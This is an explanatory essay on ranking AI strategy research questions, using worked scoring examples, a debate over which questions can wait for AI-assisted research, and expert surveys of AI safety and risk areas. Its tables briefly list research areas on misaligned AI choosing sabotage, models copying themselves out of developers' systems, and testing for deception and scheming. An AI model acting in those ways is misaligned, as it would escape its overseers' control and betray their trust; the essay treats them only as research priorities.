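The director now estimates the chance that one researcher-year will produce each study. She gives question A a 50% chance because researchers elsewhere have published data and models of AI progress that a newcomer could build on. She gives question B 20% because the researcher would need access to large computing clusters and help from hardware specialists whom the institute doesn't employ.

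- Question A: 0.5 × 16.8 = 8.4
- Question B: 0.2 × 30 = 6

A now ranks ahead of B, although the study of B would be worth more if it succeeded. The two would tie if B's chance of success were 28% instead of 20%, and the director can't reliably tell those probabilities apart. Spending a month asking who would grant access to a cluster could be worth more to her than refining the payoff estimates any further.

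The ranking also depends on the budget. If she had four researchers for the year, and they had a 70% chance of producing the study of A and a 60% chance of producing the study of B, A would score 11.8 and B would score 18, so B would be ahead again.

She hasn't used a separate figure for neglectedness. Her 50% and 20% already estimate what one more researcher would achieve, given the work others have done. Dividing by the number of people in each field would count that work twice.

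### Double counting and deserved neglect

Other people make this mistake less visibly. If 20 people study one question and 200 study another that is otherwise similar, a rater may score the crowded question as a tenth as tractable, reasoning that one more person would make little difference among 200. If someone then divides by the number of researchers, the crowded question scores 100 times lower, when it should score about ten times lower.

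The ratios prevent this only if raters use them as defined, with tractability as the share of the answer that *doubling* the work would provide. When 80,000 Hours revised its method, it replaced a qualitative score for solvability with that definition. This works in theory, but experts may find it unnatural to imagine 200 people becoming 400. If they can directly estimate what one more researcher would do, as the director did, it is simpler to leave neglectedness out of the formula and consider it when making the estimate.

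The three factors are also hard to judge separately because, as GiveWell noticed, nobody can say how much a small, medium or large success would be worth without some idea of which successes are possible. *I and T N are fundamentally different*, a short post about choosing causes, points out that importance mostly belongs to a whole cause, while the other two factors vary between the things one could do about it. One of its examples is AI safety, where every project inherits the enormous stakes of a catastrophe. Similarly, a rater might give every question about AI arms races the importance of preventing a war. The importance of a question should be the gain from answering it, and the count of researchers must cover that same question. Combining the stakes of a whole subject with the small number of people who work on one part of it would make almost any narrow question look excellent.

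A more basic objection is that people may neglect a question for good reason. Perhaps several researchers tried it and quietly gave up, or nobody would act on the answer. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, but argues that they often do, for example because they care little about future generations. Oehlsen gives other reasons that don't count against a problem: it may be new, technically complex, or risky for whoever takes it on.

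Both kinds of neglect seem common in AI strategy. A question can be neglected because the AI systems it concerns are new, or because it falls between law and computer science and neither discipline rewards work on it. It can also be neglected because the evidence needed to answer it is secret. Someone ranking questions can usually find out which kind of neglect applies by asking two or three people well placed to study the question why they haven't. If they never thought of it, or no one would pay for it, the neglect counts in the question's favour. If they spent three months on it and got nowhere, that should lower the estimate of tractability, and the question should get no extra credit for having few researchers.

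## Deciding which questions can wait

When the director scored question A at 8.4 and question B at 6, she assumed, without examining it, that nobody else would answer either question before people have to act on it. If somebody else will answer one in time, a year of her researcher's work on it adds very little.

### The argument for postponing

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, make the case for putting off some important questions in *Which questions can't we punt*, which Lizka posted on 23 February 2026. To punt a question, in their sense, is to leave it for later. Their argument has four steps:

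1. AI strategy has more open questions than its researchers have time for.
2. At some point, help from AI and growing human interest will give the field far more capacity.
3. Work that researchers add now could be worth orders of magnitude less because of this, unless it helps somebody before then or makes the AI help come sooner or work better.
4. Researchers should therefore put first the questions that bear on decisions people can't delay until then.

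The three authors make "at some point" concrete by describing an early period that ends a month or two after the field's capacity reaches 100 times today's. They guess this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Counting from the date of the post, that means early 2031, with a range of summer 2027 to 2041.

If 100 to 200 people do strategy research today, a hundredfold increase would be like having 10,000 to 20,000 of them. In a month they would do as much as the present field does in about eight years. They would also know more. For example, they may be able to observe superintelligent agents before drafting laws for them, while anyone drafting those laws today has to guess what the agents will be like.

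Few people would dispute the first step, and the second has no deadline. The argument depends mostly on the third, which holds for a given question only if the extra capacity arrives before people need the answer and enough of it goes to that question. A much larger field might also face many more questions. If the number of pressing questions grew tenfold, each would get ten times today's effort instead of 100 times, and, assuming logarithmic returns, present work on it would keep about a tenth of its value rather than a hundredth.

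The three authors also assume that AI progress will be fairly continuous, so that small upheavals tend to come before large ones of the same kind. In a very sudden takeoff, superintelligence could arrive before the field had gained much capacity, and there might be no time to catch up later.

### What to study now and what to leave

The essay sorts the early questions into five clusters. In shortened form, with examples, they are:

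- Understanding the early period: will AI development end up with a few companies, and which technologies will early AI systems speed up most?
- Preparing for early challenges: could AI systems that seek power do serious harm before anyone builds superintelligence?
- Looking ahead: which early choices will be hard to reverse, and what position should the world be in when the early period ends?
- Exploring levers: which kinds of work should people automate first, and how far can they influence the order?
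- Clarifying foundations: when several AI systems and some humans work as one, what sort of thing is the result?

For the third cluster, the authors would look ahead only to roughly the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold, because they doubt that anyone can reason reliably back from a more distant future.

The list of urgent questions includes foundational ones, although their answers rarely settle a decision. This is partly because AI may learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. Better concepts would then stay useful for longer and improve the work that AI does with them. One reader was sceptical because foundational work is the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. Both points seem right, and together they favour a few conceptual projects with a clear user.

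For later-stage topics, the authors start from the presumption that a question should wait, and make an exception when someone gives an active reason to study it now. They apply this within areas, not to whole areas:

| Area | Could wait | Worth some work now |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | How governments should deploy a superintelligence that appears in a world much like ours | How to make early systems safe enough to trust with later problems |
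| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Defences against nearer-term coups, and coalitions against later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Concepts that would help people think about it later |
| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would make a misaligned AI prefer a deal to sabotage | Whether AI systems capable of deals will exist before people want to make them |
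| AI welfare | How exactly companies should respond to different things AI systems report about themselves | Which early decisions about AI welfare would be hard to undo |
| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other) | Most of the detailed arguments | Whether it could matter early on |

Many of the questions in the right-hand column are about when an issue will arise, or what irreversible steps people might take early. Such questions are easy to miss when experts rate "AI welfare" or "space governance" as a whole in a survey, which is another reason to split areas before judging whether they can wait.

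The authors would still give most postponed questions a cheap first look, in case they are wrong about which ones can wait.

### A discount instead of a filter

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted the logic but thought it justified a smaller change than the authors proposed. People could drop a topic if they knew for certain that it would get more than 100 times as much work before anyone needed the answer, but they don't know this. The AI capacity might belong to a company with no interest in the topic, or the answer might be needed earlier than expected.

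Suppose there is a 50% chance that later researchers or AI systems will do 100 times as much work on a topic, and a 50% chance that they will add nothing appreciable. Work done today keeps about 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100% = 50.5%

The value roughly halves. With a 90% chance of later work, the same calculation gives 10.9%, a drop of about tenfold. Ord points out that one person's best project on a late topic can easily be worth more than twice their best project on an early one, in which case the late project is still the better choice after its value halves.

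If returns are logarithmic, a funder with many researchers should divide effort in proportion to each topic's weight, after reducing that weight by the chance that later work will make the topic redundant. A topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much total work as an equally important topic that can't wait, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. Suppose a funder has ten researcher-years to divide between an urgent topic and an equally important one that can wait, and nobody has worked on either. The topic that can wait gets 3.3 years if its chance of becoming redundant is 50%, and 0.9 years if the chance is 90%, which is still more than a brief first look.

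Ord notes that he assumed either overwhelming help or none, and wasn't sure how best to relax this assumption. There is a simple way to do so if returns are logarithmic. If later work multiplies the total by m, today's work keeps 1/m of its value, so the share it keeps on average is the mean of 1/m over the possible futures. Suppose the total is equally likely to stay the same, grow tenfold or grow a hundredfold. The average is then (1 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 3, or 37%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the future with no help. An analyst can therefore spend less time on whether the help will be tenfold or a hundredfold and more on the chance that there will be hardly any.

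If returns grow with the square root of the total work done, as they may in young fields, a hundredfold increase in work leaves today's work with 10% of its value instead of 1%. A 90% chance of that later work then cuts the expected value of today's work about fivefold rather than tenfold, so the case for postponing is weaker.

### Which futures the work is for

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord's mathematics but questioned the idea of a discount. He replied that if work on a late topic matters only in futures where AI help doesn't arrive in time, researchers should plan for those futures explicitly.

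Assuming that advanced AI advice won't be available can change the project itself. For example, nobody will need a study of how countries should share resources in space if there is plenty of AI advice. If there isn't, its readers will be human officials in a hurry, and a short set of workable options would be more useful to them than the first part of a long research programme. Ord agreed that this kind of conditioning is technically correct. He finds it fairly easy once a project has begun, because the researcher can imagine that no advanced AI advice will be available when the issue comes up. It is harder when choosing between projects.

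The value of a late topic also depends on how much a good answer would matter in the futures where the topic isn't redundant. Suppose a topic has a 90% chance of becoming redundant, but a good answer would be worth three times as much in the remaining futures, where nobody else can supply one. The topic then keeps about 30% of its value instead of 10%. The multiplier could just as well be below one, if those futures are so chaotic that nobody would act on the answer. Cotton-Barratt thinks that futures without timely help look significantly worse than futures with it, but he isn't sure which of them people today can influence more.

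Another possibility is to make timely help more likely, which both men consider important. Research on how to automate strategy work well is therefore valuable on either view, so someone who can't decide how large the discount should be can still rank it fairly high.

### Can anyone be 90% sure?

Ord doubts that people can often reach 90% confidence that large amounts of AI analysis will arrive in time. He lists several ways it could fail to. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools. The analysis might be needed early, because ideas take time to spread. Or AI might become excellent at engineering well before it is any good at conceptual or philosophical work. If each of these three problems had a 5% chance of occurring, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding all of them would be about 86%.

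Cotton-Barratt finds 90% quite attainable. He argues that if AI sets off enormous progress in many areas, some of the things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others, and good analysis will have become very easy before the hardest of them are possible. He compares this to people before the industrial revolution, who could reasonably have predicted much more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. He doesn't assume that people will do every sensible thing as soon as it becomes possible.

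The essay's own guess that the hundredfold capacity will arrive in 1.5 to 15 years seems at first to support Ord. Suppose that range covers the middle 80% of possibilities, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the capacity exists is then about 15% after two years, 50% after five and nearly 80% after ten. It reaches 90% only after about 15 years, so going by dates alone, there is hardly any question people care about today that we could be 90% confident can wait.

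However, many late questions don't have a fixed date. If AI progress is slow, nobody will be dividing up galaxies in 2035, because slow progress would delay the spacecraft as well as the AI advisers. The order of events is what matters for a question like this, and 90% confidence that advice comes first looks reasonable. Ord's caution seems right for questions with a fixed date, such as what to put in a treaty that governments will negotiate in 2029. Someone sorting a list of questions can therefore ask whether each one's deadline would move if AI progress slowed.

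The arrival date of artificial general intelligence is very uncertain. In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Ord describes an exercise he ran in 2017 in which eight staff members of the Future of Humanity Institute drew their forecasts. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079. He argues for spreading work across short, medium and long timelines, and thinks that people in the effective altruism movement do too little work that would be useful if AI takes longer than they expect.

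The two sides are closer in practice than the argument implies. Cotton-Barratt would bet a sizeable part of the field's effort on timely help, but not all of it, and Ord thinks timing should affect many choices at the margin.

### Reasons to start early

Some questions need work now even though their subject is far off.

Lead time is the most straightforward reason some questions can't wait. One reader of the post observed that strategy is almost entirely thinking, which AI may speed up a great deal, while other kinds of preparation, such as monitoring and defences against biological threats, have delays that thinking can't remove. A question about such preparation needs an answer by the time the work has to start, which may be years before the danger. If a country needs a monitoring network by 2031 and the network takes three years to build, someone has to work out by 2028 what it should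 detect, whatever AI can do in 2030.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. One example from the essay is the question of how entities of vastly different sizes and abilities could live together in a healthy way. The answer may not matter until late, but reaching it could take new theory and many steps that each depend on the last. AI that thinks faster than people would shorten the thinking steps, but it would help less with steps that involve waiting to see how an institution behaves.

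Another reader thought the best case for working on AI welfare now was to prevent bad norms from becoming fixed, or perhaps to establish good ones while that is still easy. If companies settle on a way of treating AI systems in the next few years and later research finds it wrong, habits, contracts and perhaps laws will make it harder to change. The reader also thought early work can make public debate saner when a topic is about to attract attention for poor reasons. The argument about norms applies to fewer topics than its supporters may hope, because someone has to say which norm is about to become fixed and who could still change it.

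Coalitions also take time to build. According to the essay, groups that form around an idea in the early period may last well into the later one, and some people may be slow to defer to strategic advice from AI. A correct analysis that arrives in 2031 may be useless if the officials who need to trust it have never heard of the problem.

Finally, people have to know what good work looks like before they can delegate it. Managers find it hard to hire for a job they have never done, and handing research to AI is likely to be similar. Suppose people have done 20 researcher-years of work on a topic and AI systems will later do the equivalent of 2,000. One more year of ordinary research would raise the total by about 0.05%. A year spent producing worked examples and marking standards that make the AI systems 1% more productive would add the equivalent of 20 researcher-years. Doing some of the research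 may be the best way to learn how to hand it over, though the reader who made the comparison with hiring wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, rather than concentrate on making the handover go well.

### How much research AI can do now

Whether AI can help in time depends on what it can already do and how fast that is changing. The evidence is much better for engineering than for conceptual judgement, and most of it comes from AI companies describing their own work.

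In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics, and that the term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some of the tasks would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is a system that could set its own research questions.

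Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures work started, so it doesn't show that each person gained the equivalent of three extra researchers.

Some of the evidence from Anthropic consists of its staff's own estimates, which may be unreliable. According to gentic.news's summary of a June 2026 Anthropic report, 130 research staff answered a poll in March, and the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model raised output about fourfold. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey in that report had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR's previous research had found that people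 answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. In strategy research too, AI could greatly increase capacity without replacing every researcher.

A comparison in the June report, described by gentic.news, provides a little evidence about models' judgement. The best model and a human each chose the next step in a research session, and the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The gentic.news summary still lists research taste, a sense of which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end, as a human advantage. Choosing the next step in a session is also easier than choosing what to study for a year.

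All of this concerns research on AI systems, where an experiment often shows within days whether an idea worked. Ord has pointed out that reinforcement learning, one of the main methods of training current models, works only on abilities where a computer can check the answer and the industry cares enough to run a lot of training. Few answers in AI strategy can be checked that way. The parts of a strategy project that resemble engineering, such as collecting data, building a model or searching a thousand documents, will probably become easy to automate first.

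Checking may also limit how much the field gains. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If checking makes up a tenth of the work in strategy research and people have to do all of it, output can't rise more than tenfold, however quickly AI does the rest. A hundredfold increase would require people's share to fall to 1%. A related worry in the essay is that early systems could bury researchers in plausible but worthless text, which would increase the amount of checking.

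When ranking questions, it therefore makes sense to treat those that depend mostly on public data and calculation as more likely to become redundant than those that depend on new concepts, private information or access to people and equipment.

### The order of A and B reverses

Answering question A, whether AI progress will be fast or slow, mostly requires public data and calculation, and AI tools can help outsiders with both. The director estimates a 50% chance that somebody else will answer it in time. Answering question B, whether inspectors can verify a large training run, requires access and hardware expertise that AI can't easily provide. She estimates a 10% chance that somebody else will answer that one in time.

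If an answer from someone else makes the institute's study worthless, each score falls in proportion:

- Question A: 8.4 × 0.5 = 4.2
- Question B: 6 × 0.9 = 5.4

B is ahead again. The result is fairly sensitive to the chance of someone else answering A, since A would keep its lead if that chance were below about 36%. She must also make sure the 50% covers only work that others have yet to do, since her tractability estimates already account for the work they have done.

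Multiplying the chances assumes that they are independent, which probably overstates A's score. If A is easy, both the director's researcher and outside researchers will probably answer it. Suppose A is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the institute and the outsiders each have an 80% chance of answering it if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Both still have a 50% chance overall, but the chance that the institute succeeds and the outsiders fail is only 16%, not 25%, and A's score falls from 4.2 to 2.7. B's score would fall less, because outsiders are unlikely to answer B. Even if they succeeded only when the institute would have too, B would score 3.

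## Turning expert ratings into a ranking

The director has made every estimate so far herself. Someone with a hundred questions can't do that, because nobody knows enough about all of them. The usual solution is to ask experts to rate the questions and combine their ratings with a formula. The clearest example in AI is the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

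### The 2025 survey

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas, grouped in 20 categories. They started from published reviews, asked about 15 specialists to suggest changes, and tested the survey on a few people before sending it out. They left out research on governance and policy, so the results don't rank AI strategy questions. The same method would work for those questions, but it would have the same weaknesses.

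Between December 2024 and March 2025, the survey team invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers that the team had picked as examples of work in each area. Fifty-three took part, a response rate of about 10%. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they didn't know well. They made 546 assessments, about ten per person but only 5.2 per area.

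For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** "Resolving the core challenges of this sub-area", and putting the solutions into practice, "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** "An additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's problems.

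The promise score is the average importance rating multiplied by the average tractability rating, so the highest possible score is 25. These areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
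| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for the ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Practical testing and monitoring generally ranked well, and traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise funders with less than $10 million and a two-year horizon to support tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI, and work on the risks of many AI systems interacting.

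They also list nine areas that respondents rated as important but much harder to make progress on:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling who can access a model, and how | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Securing the software and hardware supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
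| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Keeping data and models secret while computers process them | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Six of the nine are about security. O'Brien and colleagues think these six probably need larger programmes lasting several years, which governments are well placed to fund. Access control ranks 44th even though only two areas had a higher importance rating, which shows how much the $10 million in the tractability statement matters. A government with $500 million to spend could reasonably put it near the top, so it helps that the survey's table shows both ratings as well as their product.

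### How precise are the ranks?

The area in first place had three importance ratings, all 5s, and four tractability ratings, so at least one person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance 3, its average importance rating would have been 4.5 and its promise score 19.1, and it would have dropped to a tie for fourth place.

For other areas we can estimate how much the score might change if a different group of similar experts had answered. O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of the ratings, a measure of how far they spread around their average, for 15 areas: five on which experts agreed strongly and ten on which they disagreed. If I and T are the average ratings, s² is the variance of each set of ratings, and n is the number of people who gave them, then:

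standard error of the score ≈ √(T² × s²(I) / n(I) + I² × s²(T) / n(T))

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For the oversight of AI agents, the nine importance ratings have a variance of 0.50 and the nine tractability ratings have a variance of 0.44. The standard error is 1.43, so the interval around its score of 19.7 is about 16.9 to 22.5. The scores of all areas ranked 1st to 16th lie within that interval, even though this is one of the five areas on which raters agreed most.

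Building AI systems with a structure that people can formally verify is at the other extreme. It scored 13.1 and had 12 ratings on each scale, more than most areas, but the variances were high, at 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. The interval goes from about 8.2 to 18.0, which covers every place from 11th to 71st out of 76. The average tractability rating of 3.3 describes this area poorly, because a variance near 3 on a five-point scale means that many people chose answers near the two ends. Finding out what they disagree about would be more useful than the average.

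The formula treats the two ratings as independent. If people who think an area important also tend to think it tractable, the intervals should be wider. If the errors in the two averages were perfectly correlated, the interval for overseeing agents would be 15.7 to 23.7. The formula is also unreliable for very small samples. Three identical ratings have a variance of zero, so the formula would treat the importance of the first-ranked area as known exactly.

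Small samples also tend to push areas towards the ends of a ranking. The eight areas with exactly three importance ratings came 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Part of this pattern may be real, since most of the low-ranked areas concern the theory of deep learning, which may do little to prevent severe harm soon. A few strict raters may also have judged several of those areas. But the average of three ratings varies more by chance than the average of 15, so anyone who reads only the top of the list will see some areas that happened to get generous raters. Six of the top ten had only three or four importance ratings.

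The ranking covers 76 areas because O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 others that had two or fewer ratings on either scale. This removed every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. Several of the dropped areas are close to AI strategy, such as ways to audit AI, ways to limit the concentration of power, and tests of how well AI can do AI research. Their absence shows only that few respondents rated them, not that they ranked low.

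The published top 15 also contains an error. O'Brien and colleagues say that every area on it averaged at least 4 on both scales, but the area in 11th place, on safety when several AI systems interact, averaged 3.86 for tractability, and the one in 12th, on how language models reason, averaged 3.5. Exactly 15 areas in the full table meet this threshold. The areas in 16th place, on communication between AI systems, and 19th, on aligning AI with the values of many different people, should replace the 11th and 12th.

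### What multiplying the ratings does

Multiplying importance by tractability makes sense if both are quantities, as they are in Cotton-Barratt's three ratios, but the survey's ratings measure agreement with a statement. For example, an expert who thinks work in one area would cut the risk of severe harm by 10% and work in another by half might strongly agree that both reductions are significant, and give both areas a 5.

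This scoring method understates large differences in value. The best possible score is only 25 times the worst, so the scores couldn't reflect one area being a hundred times as valuable as another. In practice, the first-ranked area scored about four and a half times as much as the last. For a funder who wants to divide money in proportion to value, the size of these differences matters more than the exact order.

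The order depends partly on how the organisers number the answers, which is an arbitrary choice. If they had numbered them from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control would have fallen from 44th place to 48th, even though every respondent would have ticked the same boxes. This is because subtracting one point from each rating hurts areas with one high and one low rating more than areas with two middling ones.

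Another problem is that different people rated different areas. An area that averages 4 on both scales scores 16, which was enough for 19th place. If its raters had been half a point more generous on each scale, it would have scored 20.25 and come second. All the areas in the multi-agent category ranked in the top 30, each with about seven raters, who were probably much the same people. The category may be that promising, or its raters may be enthusiasts, but readers can't tell which from the published averages.

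Enthusiasm is a particular worry here because the team recruited people through their publications and let them choose which areas to rate. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues interpret this as broad optimism about what research can achieve, but it could equally show that people believe in their own fields. The team suggests that future surveys ask respondents which areas they work in, so that analysts can allow for any such bias.

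### Scoring against several criteria

Researchers in global health often use a method developed by the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which breaks the judgement into smaller ones. Organisers first define the population, the period and the kinds of research they have in mind, and collect questions. Experts then judge each question against a list of criteria, usually these five:

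- Could researchers answer it ethically?
- Would the answer lead to an effective treatment or programme?
- Could health services deliver and afford the result?
- How much disease could it prevent?
- Would it help disadvantaged people?

Experts rate each research question on each criterion, answering yes (1 point), no (0) or undecided (0.5), or leaving a blank if they don't know enough. A question's score on a criterion is the average of the answers, and its overall score is the average of its criterion scores, usually out of 100. Organisers can also ask a wider group, such as patients and officials, how much weight each criterion should have.

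If a question scored 60, 80, 40, 70 and 50 on the five criteria, its average score would be 60. If every expert thought the question was impossible to answer, the first score would be 0 but the average would still be 48, even though nobody should fund the research. Multiplying the scores avoids this error, because a zero on any criterion makes the product zero.

In AI strategy, the criteria could be whether one researcher could answer the question in a year, whether a named decision depends on the answer, whether the decision-maker would act on it, and whether no one else will provide it in time. A question that clearly fails any of these isn't worth ranking, so it seems better to remove such questions first and average the scores of only those that remain. The answers are quick to give and show why a question did badly. But a share of yes votes measures agreement, much as the five-point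 ratings do, so it can't show that one question is a hundred times as valuable as another.

### Comparing questions in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two questions is more valuable than to give either one a number. A pairwise comparison asks them to do this many times, and a formula then turns the answers into a scale. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each question a strength v and assumes that the chance of a person preferring question i to question j is:

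v(i) / (v(i) + v(j))

If eight people in ten prefer X to Y, X is four times as strong as Y. If nine in ten prefer Y to Z, Y is nine times as strong as Z, so X is 36 times as strong as Z. The scale has no upper limit. Raters choose between options instead of awarding points, so a generous rater has no more influence than a strict one.

However, strength in this sense measures how reliably people prefer one question to another, which may have little to do with how much better it is. If everybody agreed that X was slightly better than Y, the formula would make X infinitely stronger.

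A solution is to ask people directly how many times as valuable one question is as the other. Suppose the director asks ten people to compare a year's work on question B with a year's work on question A, and they say B would be 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 10 times as valuable. The ordinary average is about 2.5, which favours B. But if she had asked how many times as valuable A was as B, the same opinions would have averaged about 1.3, which favours A. She can avoid this contradiction by using the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten answers. B is then about 1.4 times as valuable as A whichever way round she asks.

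Ratios can also show whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who thinks X is three times as valuable as Y, and Y five times as valuable as Z, should think X is 15 times as valuable as Z. If she says four times, she needs to reconsider at least one of her answers.

The main drawback of comparing questions in pairs is the number of comparisons. A hundred questions make 4,950 pairs, which would take one person about 41 hours at 30 seconds each. Organisers can split the pairs among many people, or skip most pairs as long as a chain of comparisons connects every question to every other. They can also ask people to compare each question with a few familiar reference questions. With three references, a hundred questions need about 300 comparisons, or two and a half hours. Language models can make far more comparisons than people can.

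### Letting experts see one another's reasons

In all the methods so far, experts could answer once, alone. The Delphi method adds further rounds, in which the organisers show everyone the group's anonymous answers and people can revise their own. This lets experts correct their answers if they misread a question or missed a good objection. Anonymity also makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague.

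In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used the method to find the best questions for research on forecasting AI, which includes the director's question A. They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered four open questions about what the field should study. The organisers merged duplicates, grouped the suggestions and sent them back for comment. Twelve of the 15 then rated the questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

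The question rated most important was how best to check forecasts of AI progress against historical data or near-term developments, with an average of 4.62 from eight raters. A 95% interval for that average would run from about 4.1 to the top of the scale. About ten questions have averages in that range, so this one's first place isn't secure.

The feasibility ratings are more informative than such small differences. Experts thought it about equally important to learn how effective long-term forecasting can be (4.10) and how to combine and report measures of progress (4.09), but they rated the first question less feasible to answer (2.13) than the second (4.31). Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the importance and feasibility ratings side by side and didn't multiply them. They also warned readers against dismissing questions with low scores, since at least one expert had proposed each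 as a priority.

These experts discussed the questions first and rated them once, at the end. The study is therefore more informative about how to build a list than about whether people rate better after seeing one another's scores.

In an MIT and Queensland study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three. In September 2025, for each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, with and without cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. The survey filled in their earlier answers, which saved time and may help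 explain why so many people finished, but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Saeri and colleagues required at least ten raters per risk, and the numbers ranged from 34 to 163. They published intervals too. These are the five most severe risks if everyone carries on as they are:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
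| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

All five intervals include 17%, so even with dozens of raters for each risk, the study can't show which of the five is most likely to be catastrophic. Their average severities differ by only 0.05 points. More raters wouldn't necessarily bring agreement. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and Saeri and colleagues conclude that the method exposed these disagreements without resolving them.

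The study also shows how much a ranking depends on the wording of the question. The team asked all the experts to pick the three risks that most concerned them, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, but false information and competitive dynamics were no longer in the top five. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth on this measure but 20th by severity.

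Repeated rounds of rating seem most useful when some experts have information that others lack, or when they interpret a question differently. They help less when experts disagree about values. Experts may also move their ratings towards the group's just to conform, so agreement at the end is weak evidence that they are right. A separate test is needed to find out whether their ratings predict useful research.

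### What a ranking of risks adds

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how tractable each risk was or which remedies would work, but their list can still help people rank questions in three ways.

The size of a risk puts a rough limit on the importance of questions about it, because no answer can be worth more than removing the risk altogether. A question about a small risk therefore needs some other reason to rank high. But the limit's accuracy depends on how harm is defined. In this study, the worldwide collapse of democracy counted as a catastrophe on the same level as $100 billion in losses, and few people would consider the two equally bad.

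The difference between the two futures suggests where existing remedies might fall short. With cost-effective efforts, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, to 7%, while the chance from concentrated power fell by about seven points, to 11%. This may mean that people have better ideas for reducing the harm from competition than for keeping power dispersed, which would make new ideas more valuable for the second problem. Saeri and colleagues advise caution about such interpretations, because experts may have imagined different policies and because risks that start higher have more room to fall.

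The third use is to find gaps in a list of questions. Concentration of power is among the most severe risks in the MIT study, but the 2025 survey dropped its area on limiting the concentration of power because too few people had rated it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the risk study, suggests that problems like this may need competition policy and labour protections as well as guardrails on AI models. A survey restricted to technical research would omit questions about such policies, however carefully it combined the ratings.

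### A design that fits the evidence

An organiser should first decide how many ratings each question needs. Suppose a question averages 4 for importance and 4 for tractability, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point. Its promise score is 16, and the 95% interval depends on the number of raters:

| Raters per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 ± 5.5 |
| 10 | 16 ± 3.5 |
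| 25 | 16 ± 2.2 |
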